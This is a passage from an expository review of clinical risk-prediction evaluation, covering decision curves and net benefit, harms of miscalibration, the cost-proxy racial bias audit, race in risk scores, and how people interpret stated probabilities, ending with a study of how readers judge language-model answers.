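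Calibration is not necessary, though, because Hoessly's conditions require only that each of the two event rates be on the correct side of the threshold. Even decision calibration is stricter, since it requires the average forecast on each side of the threshold to be right. For example, when Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model ADNEX on 894 women scheduled for surgery, it underestimated risk across almost the whole range, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. At a threshold of 10%, however, 72% of the 578 women it flagged had cancer, compared with 6% of the 316 it didn't flag. Its net benefit was 0.44, against 0.43 for giving every woman the more extensive surgery. That difference amounts to 13 fewer needless extensive operations per 100 women.

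The no-harm result applies to patients as a whole. Hoessly notes that a calibrated model can still do harm within subgroups. At a threshold of 15%, for example, the earlier flat 20% forecast harms the half of patients whose risk is only 10% by placing them above the threshold.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, points out that avoiding harm in this sense is also a weak standard. Suppose the three-group model wrongly gave its 20% group a forecast of 8%. At a threshold of 12%, it would score 55 net true positives per 1,000 patients, more than treating everyone (34) or no one (0). Correcting that forecast would raise the score to 82.

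### Which errors do harm, and at which thresholds

Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), used simulations to find out when miscalibration makes using a model worse than using no model. Each model had one predictor, whose values tended to be higher in patients who had the event. They varied the size of this difference to obtain AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. The event happened in 1%, 20% or 70% of patients, and each simulation had 500,000 patients, so chance hardly affected the results.

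They then distorted the forecasts without changing their order, which left the AUC the same. In one version, every patient's forecast odds were about 2.7 times too high, so someone with a 20% risk got a forecast of 40%. In others, the forecasts were too low, too extreme, or too close to the average.

| Error in the forecasts | Can be worse than treating everyone | Can be worse than treating no one |
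|---|---|---|
| Too high | No | At thresholds above the base rate |
| Too low | At thresholds below the base rate | No |
| Too extreme | At thresholds below the base rate | At thresholds above the base rate |
| Too close to the average | No | No |

Hoessly's conditions explain the pattern. If all forecasts are too high, patients with forecasts below the threshold have even lower risks, so leaving them untreated is right. But some flagged patients have risks below the threshold, and with enough of them the event rate in the flagged group drops below it. Forecasts that are too low cause the reverse problem. When forecasts are too close to the average, patients with very low forecasts have even lower risks, and patients with very high forecasts have even higher risks.

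Every kind of miscalibration lowered net benefit, but the loss was smaller for models with a higher AUC and for thresholds near the base rate. Van Calster and Vickers also simulated adding a marker to a calibrated model, raising its AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. If the larger model was miscalibrated, it could be less useful than the original despite its higher AUC.

Van Calster and Vickers's real example concerns men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes afterwards in case they still contain tumour, but the operation doesn't help if the remaining tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers used the records of 150 patients in Norway to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUC fell from 0.85 in Norway to 0.77 in Indiana. The calibration slope in Indiana was 0.53, where 1 is ideal and lower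 values mean the forecasts are too extreme.

As in the simulations, the model did harm at both low and high thresholds. It was worse than classifying every patient as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds from 65% to 90%. The upper range is probably the important one, because the predicted event is benign tissue. Acting on a high forecast therefore means leaving the nodes in, and few surgeons would do that unless they were fairly sure there was no tumour. After Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, it was no longer worse than either default. However, they fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

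They also found the pattern in other researchers' results. NICE Framingham, the cardiovascular model that overestimated risk, was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and above, in a population where fewer than 9% of people had the event. In a comparison of two prostate cancer models, the base rate was 41%. The Sunnybrook model had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but underestimated risk at lower thresholds, where using it was worse than biopsying every man. Neither model was better than biopsying every man unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

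### Finding the cause before recalibrating

Since recalibration removed the harm in the testicular cancer example, it might seem the obvious response whenever a model is miscalibrated. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that researchers should first find out why the forecasts are wrong. (Vickers is one of the co-authors.)

In one hypothetical case, Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. If B's methods are unusual, a version recalibrated to B's patients will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If B is about to adopt A's methods, the original will soon be better even at B. In both cases, the recalibrated version would look good in a published study.

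Models can be miscalibrated in new settings for different reasons. One prostate cancer model came from a research trial that asked every man about his family history. Ordinary medical records often mention a relative's cancer only if it was serious, so men with a recorded family history are at higher risk there than in the trial. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in hospitals with different admission and sedation practices. Knowing these causes helps in judging how a model will perform at hospitals that have never tested it. Testing each site separately would often be impractical, since about 5,000 American hospitals have intensive care units and many of those units have fewer than five beds.

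In another of their examples, a model overestimated the risk of heart disease and diabetes in an Australian study, partly because more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs than when its developers collected their data. Lowering the forecasts would calibrate them for people who receive today's treatment, but might make them worse for deciding who should start a statin, because that decision depends on the risk without one.

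Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that hospitals may lack, and that recalibration often helps. Mishra and colleagues would consider recalibration whenever there is evidence that it could meaningfully improve decisions. A hospital that can't find the cause still has to decide how to treat its patients, and using forecasts it knows are badly wrong is hard to defend. Researchers who plan to publish a corrected model have a stronger reason to wait.

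### Thresholds with no costs behind them

Net benefit means little if the threshold doesn't reflect the harms of false positives and false negatives. Many researchers instead take the threshold from the data, often choosing the one that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of events the model flags) plus specificity (the share of non-events it doesn't flag) minus 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine, and implies that the best threshold is the base rate.

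Rousson and Zumbrunn show the effect with data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model with six predictors had a higher net benefit than both default policies at thresholds from about 15% to 50%, provided each decision-maker used their own threshold. Applying the Youden index's cut-off of 30.6% to everyone made net benefit fall quickly below that of one of the default policies as a decision-maker's real threshold moved away from 30.6%.

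Some recent papers still choose thresholds at least partly for statistical reasons. *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone* (2026) reports a prostate cancer model's net benefit at thresholds of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the 30% threshold comes from the Youden index. The two higher thresholds are above the range that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable for a biopsy. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026) uses thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because they are above the usual rate of bleeding after a tonsillectomy. But one of the interventions it considers is closer monitoring, which could be worthwhile at a much lower risk of bleeding if it is cheap and harmless.

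Defenders of decision curves reply that these are misuses, and that nobody can avoid choosing a threshold. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the model doesn't help them decide. This is a good reply, but it means a decision curve is only as informative as the discussion of harms that came before it, and readers of a published curve can easily miss that no such discussion took place.

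*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, guidance published by Van Calster and his co-authors in 2025, assesses 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the harm that errors cause. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning and ignores true negatives, meets neither.

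When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, the strictly proper measures all improved, but most summary measures of classification, such as accuracy, became markedly worse. A developer who relied on accuracy, which is not strictly proper, would have rejected the correction. The guidance recommends always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the event.

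### Patients who want different things

Each point on a decision curve applies one threshold to every patient, but patients and doctors disagree about what the threshold should be. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (Piovani, Sokou and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical oncologists considering chemotherapy and radiotherapy after surgery for endometrial cancer. One would treat at a 5% risk that the cancer will spread, accepting 19 needless treatments for each patient who needs treatment. The other is more worried about side effects and would wait until the risk reached 50%, accepting only one needless treatment for each patient who needs it.

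Vickers and colleagues answer that the curve covers a range of thresholds because patients' preferences differ. If a model has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, doctors can use it without knowing a particular patient's preferences. If it is best at only some thresholds, Vickers and colleagues would usually call its benefit unproven or limit its use to settings where the matching preferences are common.

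That answer assumes people with different thresholds have similar risks. In the earlier example, where the model gives everyone a 20% forecast, the patients with a true risk of 10% might be the ones who most fear the disease and have a threshold of 15%. The curve, calculated from all patients, would show a gain of 59 net true positives per 1,000 from treating them, but the actual result for these patients would be a loss of 59 per 1,000. The same problem could arise if younger patients have lower risks but worry more about missing a cancer. Analysts can check for it by drawing separate curves for such groups, if they have enough data.

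### Small samples

Net benefit is an estimate from a sample, and researchers disagree about how to treat the uncertainty. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) showed how to calculate confidence intervals for net benefit. But in *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that requiring statistical significance would usually do harm.

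One example is an invented study of 600 men who would all normally have a prostate biopsy. The model is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.76. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers, but it isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). To have a reasonable chance of showing significance, a study would need four or five times as many men at a threshold of 10%, and about 12,000 men at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few.

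A doctor can't wait for that study, because the next patient needs a decision now. Vickers and colleagues compare the doctor's choice to choosing between two buses to a station. If one has arrived on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, it makes sense to take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance. They would use uncertainty to decide whether more research is worth its cost, which is the purpose of value-of-information analysis.

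The argument works well when the two options are equally easy to adopt and the estimates are fair. But switching to a new model takes time and money, and according to the 2019 guide, a small gain may not justify a model that requires an invasive test. A bigger problem is that developers often test a model on the patients they used to build it, which makes it look better than it is. The study of men in the PSA grey zone found a benefit at thresholds from about 1% to 48% in its training data, but limited benefit in a validation set of 63 patients. With such evidence, having the highest estimated net benefit is not enough reason to adopt a model. Hoessly recommends showing confidence bands, but because of this dispute, the guidance by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues exempts net benefit from its advice to report confidence intervals.

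### What the records leave out

The formula gives every true positive the same value, which assumes that treatment benefits everyone who would have the event equally. Vickers and colleagues reply that the threshold already includes the treatment's effect. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm when a patient's risk of heart attack is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the two would be equal at a risk of 5%.

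This accounts for the drug's average effect but not for how that effect varies between patients. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks in one group and none in another, no single threshold would be right for both. Decision-curve analysis can be adapted for models that predict each patient's benefit, but this version needs data from a randomised trial.

Decision curves also take the recorded outcomes as given, so they can favour a harmful self-fulfilling prediction. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, treating everyone would save 100 more lives than using the model. But the model's net benefit at its 50% threshold, calculated from the centre's later records, would be 0.2, compared with −0.1 for treating everyone.

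Finally, the calculation assumes that doctors treat every patient above the threshold and no one below it. If doctors treated only half of the 300 patients flagged by the better model in the first example, chosen without regard to their risk, its net benefit would fall from 0.068 to 0.034, below the 0.053 from treating everyone. Doctors with information that wasn't in the model might instead increase the net benefit by correctly choosing which flagged patients not to treat.

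Clinicians may also not use the model at all. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on more than 220,000 heart surgery patients in which machine-learning models had an AUC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk score. Decision curves also suggested a higher net benefit for some of the new models, although they were no better calibrated. Surgeons still mostly use the established scores.

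## Audits of risk scores in use

Decision-curve analysis takes the recorded outcome as given, so it can't show that a model predicts the wrong thing. An auditor of a score that hospitals already use can check this if they have other records of the same patients. In one American audit, a well-calibrated score directed help to the wrong people. In another, models that were badly miscalibrated for some racial groups led to almost the same decisions as models that weren't.

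### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex illnesses care management programs with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms. The algorithm did not use race, and predicted each patient's medical costs in the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

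The researchers had scores, bills and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check the score against both cost and health. It was well calibrated for cost. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Using earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

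This is because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

### Why checking costs couldn't reveal the fault

Suppose care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A model correctly predicts that everyone in a group will cost $8,000. The white patients in that group have four conditions each, and the Black patients have five. The forecasts are calibrated for both races, but a hospital that ranks patients by them will give a Black patient with five conditions the same priority as a white patient with four.

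More accurate cost forecasts can't fix this, and neither can multicalibration. The best-response theorem doesn't apply because the hospital's payoff depends on illness, while the forecast is about money. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The usual checks compare forecasts with the outcome the developer chose, so they can't show whether it was the right outcome to predict.

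### Changing the prediction target

To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect so large an increase from a new algorithm, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, and never brought in sicker white patients from below the cut-off.

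As a more realistic test, the researchers also trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each model's score.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
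| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, the part a care program might reduce. A hospital therefore had little reason to predict total cost unless its goal was to identify expensive patients.

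When the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, without changing the algorithm's other inputs or training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They ran the test on stored records, so it doesn't measure any change in who received care.

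The paper said the collaboration would continue and aimed to include improvements in a later version. It didn't name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the developer as Optum. A commentary by the civil liberties group NYCLU identified the algorithm as Impact Pro and reported that New York officials had asked its seller, UnitedHealth Group, to show that it did not discriminate. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), began checking its own cost-based scores for the same problem.

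Researchers have since used the case to develop more general tests. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that compares possible prediction targets before anyone builds a full model. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, to identify the least biased target in a test based on the health-costs case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study the choice of inputs. Some inputs, such as how close a patient lives to a specialist, could improve a forecast of spending while making it a worse guide to illness.

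### Risk models that leave out race

The care-program algorithm did not use race. Whether medical models should use race is a separate dispute. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much using race matters for decisions.

They started with three established models that include race. For each person, they calculated the risk the model would give if the person were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian and everything else stayed the same. They then averaged the four results, weighting each result by that group's share of people with the same other characteristics. The average is the risk the model would predict without using the person's race.

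If the original models are correct, the versions without race were substantially miscalibrated. They underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. But adding race back changed few recommendations.

| Disease | Threshold | Recommendation | Unchanged by adding race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from adding race |
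|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | Statin | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | Preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | CT scan | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

One unit of benefit here is the value of intervening for one person who has or will develop the disease, before subtracting the cost of the intervention. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases.

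The gains are small partly because most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that correcting the estimate doesn't change their recommendation. Those whose recommendations change gain little, because their risk is close to the threshold. Suppose someone's true cardiovascular risk is 8.5%, but a model without race estimates it at 7%, so they don't get a statin. The loss is 0.01 units, so a hundred such mistakes do as much harm as failing to treat one person who was certain to develop the disease. Dividing the gains in the table by the number of changed recommendations suggests that this example is typical for cardiovascular disease. For the two cancers, the average person affected was less than half a percentage point from the threshold.

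This audit treats the original models as accurate, which is a weakness. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, acknowledge that the cardiovascular model, the pooled cohort equations, overestimates risk in every racial group. The 2.0 in the table is therefore the gain from matching a miscalibrated benchmark.

One audit compared forecasts with actual cases of diabetes among about 18,000 Americans. A model based only on age and body mass index was clearly miscalibrated by race. Adding race left 94% of screening recommendations unchanged and raised the total benefit by 0.2%. An earlier analysis, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), put the average gain from including race at about $7.77 for each Asian person, $1.60 for each white person and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic people. Yet *Designing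 Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model without race underestimates diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people. The size of a group's calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much its members lose when race is left out.

### When places are limited

These results depend on each threshold being the point where benefits and harms are equal. If a treatment is scarce, the threshold depends instead on how many places there are, and people just below it may have a lot to gain.

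Coots, Saghafian and colleagues imagine that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population, can get statins. In that scenario, someone wrongly left out at 12% loses 4.5 percentage points of expected benefit instead of almost nothing. For Black patients, using race in the model would add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 people to the existing 533 or so. The care management program also has limited capacity, so mistakes at its cut-off are more serious than mistakes at a statin threshold.

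### The dispute over using race

Supporters of including race see it as one more piece of information that can improve a forecast. Manski (2021) makes this case in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* and adds that patients who dislike the use of race might still accept it if the health benefits were large enough. The gains that Coots, Saghafian and colleagues found suggest that the benefits to each individual are often too small to meet that condition. Across a whole country, though, even 2 units per 10,000 people would add up to 20,000 units for every 100 million.

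Including race in a risk model can also compensate for poor records. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson on family history, which medical records capture less well for some racial groups than for others. A model that includes race can give family history less weight for patients in groups where it is less reliable.

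Opponents say that using race in risk scores encourages doctors to see it as biology. *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* (Lin, 2025) cites a study of more than 230,000 people that found gradual genetic variation within self-identified racial groups. This is a good argument against treating race as a genetic category, but it doesn't show that race has no predictive value, since race can be associated with disease through poverty, pollution or access to care.

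In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen describes the discomfort of having to ask or guess a patient's race to use the pooled cohort equations. Nolen welcomes their replacement, PREVENT, which leaves out race, and suggests that this change made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also uses more recent data and adds kidney function, so its accuracy can't be credited to the removal of race alone.

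Some of these disputes can be avoided by replacing race with another measurement, as in kidney medicine. Older equations estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same test results. According to Coots, Linn and colleagues, those estimates were roughly right on average, and hospitals that dropped the adjustment made Black patients look sicker than they were. A later equation used a second blood marker, cystatin C, instead of race and was about as well calibrated.

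### Counting the decisions that change

American heart guidelines adopted PREVENT in March 2026. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used survey data on 24,199 adults to estimate whose treatment the change would affect. Under the strongest class of recommendation, the number of Americans taking statins or advised to take them would fall by 3.0 million. The share would fall by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among white adults.

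The effect is much larger than the previous audit might suggest, because the guidelines changed more than the use of race. Averaging over race raises estimated risk for some groups and lowers it for others, but PREVENT lowers estimates in general. The median ten-year risk was 6.0% under the old equations and 2.5% under PREVENT. Switching equations alone would have removed 10.4 million people, and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% restored 7.4 million. A weaker class of recommendation would add 20.8 million people overall, mainly because it also uses 30-year risk.

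The number of changed recommendations doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off, so an audit also needs to estimate the benefit to the people affected. If the old equations overestimated risk, some of the 3.0 million had little to gain from a statin. Diao and colleagues worry that the change will widen existing gaps, since Black adults have higher cardiovascular death rates and are already less likely to get recommended statins.

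Auditors also need to ask whether a model predicts the right outcome, even when the model doesn't use race. Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than white women, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. A model that correctly predicts who will get breast cancer could therefore give Black women low priority for prevention even if the aim is to prevent deaths.

### Causes and users

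Records can show that spending differs between equally ill patients, but it is hard to tell from them why. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that patients with Black doctors accepted more preventive care.

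Where a score is safe to use can depend on why one group had better outcomes in its data. One heart failure score gives Black patients a lower risk of dying in hospital because they died less often in the data used to build it. Coots, Linn and colleagues suggest that the Black patients admitted to those hospitals may have had unusually good access to cardiologists. If so, the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at a hospital that mostly serves people with little access to care.

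Records also show little about how people use a score. In the care program, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. With the same enrolment rates in each score range, choosing patients at random within each range would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Doctors saw additional information about patients but corrected only a little of the algorithm's fault. Some may have trusted the score too much, and others may have recommended sicker patients who then declined or weren't eligible, but enrolment records can't distinguish between these explanations.

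## Experiments on how people read a stated probability

The best-response theorem assumes that people take a forecast at face value, which they can do only if they know what the number means. Hospital records seldom show how a doctor or patient interpreted a score, so researchers have asked people directly. Much of this research uses weather forecasts, because most people see them every day.

### A 30% chance of rain

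Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what such a forecast means. They offered three readings: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of the people in each European city did. Most Europeans who got it wrong thought it would rain for 30% of the time, and people in all four European cities most often picked "days like tomorrow" as the worst reading.

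Gigerenzer and colleagues blame a missing reference class, the set of cases that the 30% is a share of. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

A 20% risk from an AI model is also a share of some group, usually the patients who get that score, but people can't tell which group from the number alone.

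Long exposure to probability forecasts doesn't seem to teach people much about what they mean. American media have reported chances of rain since 1965 and Dutch media since 1975, while Greek media didn't report them at all. Yet people in Amsterdam were no better at choosing the right reading than people in the other European cities. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. For example, the Dutch weather service's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places".

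These mistakes had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, people with the correct reading said the chance of rain would have to be 56% for them to take an umbrella on an hour's walk, compared with 54% for people with the "time" reading and 51% for those with the "region" reading. The "time" reading could matter more in other decisions. Suppose a couple would move their wedding indoors if the chance of any rain were above 50%. They should stay outdoors at 30%, but if they think the forecast means rain for 30% of the day, they will be certain it will rain and move indoors.

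The proposed remedy is to add a sentence explaining that when forecasters make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day three times out of ten. The survey didn't test whether this wording works.

### Rare, common and likely

Many doctors describe risks in words rather than numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands these words. The last column below comes from the few studies that reported individual answers.

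| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest individual readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% and 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% and 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% and 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 20% and 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% and 100% |

On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients, and a "common" one affects 1% to 10%. The average reader overestimates the risk of a rare side effect at least a hundredfold. So a patient who would accept a risk of up to 2% might refuse a drug whose real risk is 0.05%, even if that figure is perfectly calibrated.

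Some of this error probably comes from how researchers ask the question, since few people asked for a percentage will write 0.05. In one of the reviewed studies, 262 women attending breast cancer check-ups could choose only from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, which is within the official range.

Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. Publishing a table of definitions doesn't help much because readers rarely look at it. In an earlier experiment with sentences from IPCC reports, people opened the linked table about one time in eight.

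Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared several ways of showing readers the numerical range that a probability phrase stands for. They showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the average match with the official ranges was 32%. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised it to 66%. Linking to a table of the ranges or showing them in a pop-up box helped much less.

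Andreadis and colleagues examined the preferences of 12 groups, and in 10 of them most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Doctors who use words instead of numbers to spare their patients may be misjudging what those patients want.

### Choices with and without a number

Many people misunderstand a chance of rain, but experiments on people's choices suggest that forecasters should still state it rather than just advise people what to do. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that giving the chance as a number helps people tell when a precaution is worthwhile and increases their trust in the forecast. These benefits didn't depend on higher education. A review of the wider research, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, also concludes that probabilities generally improve the public's decisions if forecasters present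 them well.

These findings are compatible with the rain survey, because someone who can't define a 60% chance of rain still knows that it calls for more caution than a 20% chance. The experiments mostly compare people who see a probability with people who don't. They can therefore show that the number helps, but not that anyone uses it as well as possible, which is the standard in the best-response theorem. Weather is also unusually familiar. People find out the next day whether it rained, whereas a patient may see a ten-year risk of heart disease once and never learn whether it was a good estimate.

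### How much weight a number gets

Someone can understand a probability correctly and still give it too much or too little weight. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, describes this with a weighting function. A stated probability p influences a choice as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from people's choices. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones. At 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a 90% chance gets a weight of about 79% and a 10% chance gets about 17%.

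This can change decisions. A person whose threshold is 85% should act on a 90% forecast, but won't if they treat it like 79%. Someone with a threshold of 15% will wrongly act on a 10% forecast if they treat it as more than 15%. The weights describe choices, not beliefs, so someone who treats 90% like 79% may still correctly say that the event will happen nine times out of ten.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to cancel out this distortion by applying the inverse of the function to probabilities before displaying them. If people treat 90% like 79%, a program should display a 79% chance as 90%. Likewise, it should display a 17% chance as 10%, because people treat 10% like 17%.

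They tested this in two tasks, with forecasts made by neural networks. In the first, 150 people each saw forecasts for 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the forecast chance of repayment and could then change their rating. After each case, participants in both tasks learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

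Each person saw one of five displays:

- the network's original forecasts
- the same forecasts after calibration by isotonic regression
- the calibrated forecasts with the prospect theory correction
- the original forecasts with that correction
- numbers like those in the third display, but with outcomes drawn at random.

Calibration reduced the ECE of the forecasts from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but people's ratings correlated about as strongly with the original forecasts as with the calibrated ones. Adding the correction to the calibrated forecasts raised the correlation significantly in both tasks, although in the loan task the correlation was not significantly higher than with the corrected original forecasts. Trust was lowest for the random display and didn't differ significantly among the other four.

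Ratings can correlate more strongly with the forecast without being better decisions, as the loan task's bonus scheme shows. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if they didn't, while a 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 were equivalent bets against repayment. At a 60% chance of repayment, a 5 therefore earns 2 cents on average and a 4 earns only 1 cent. People earn the most on average by giving a 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not and a 1 whenever it is less likely. Someone whose ratings rose gradually with the forecast would follow it more closely but earn less. Comparing the bonuses people earned with each display would have been a better test.

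The correction also pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and spreading numbers out tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to each number as before. Nizri and colleagues point out that the random display used similar numbers and had a significantly lower correlation. But people who saw that display repeatedly saw the forecasts fail, which gave them a separate reason to ignore the numbers.

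Even if the correction improves decisions, the displayed number no longer matches how often the event happens. It would rain on only about 79% of the days labelled 90%, which would mislead anyone who took the label literally or added up such forecasts to plan for the number of rainy days. The experiment also used one value of γ for everyone, so the display would overcorrect for people who already weigh probabilities accurately.

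### What readers infer from a language model's answer

Chatbots usually don't display a probability with their answers, so users judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

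Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal confidence. They then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In the table, the predicted event is that the model's answer is correct.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's confidence (points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| ECE of readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
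| ECE of readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
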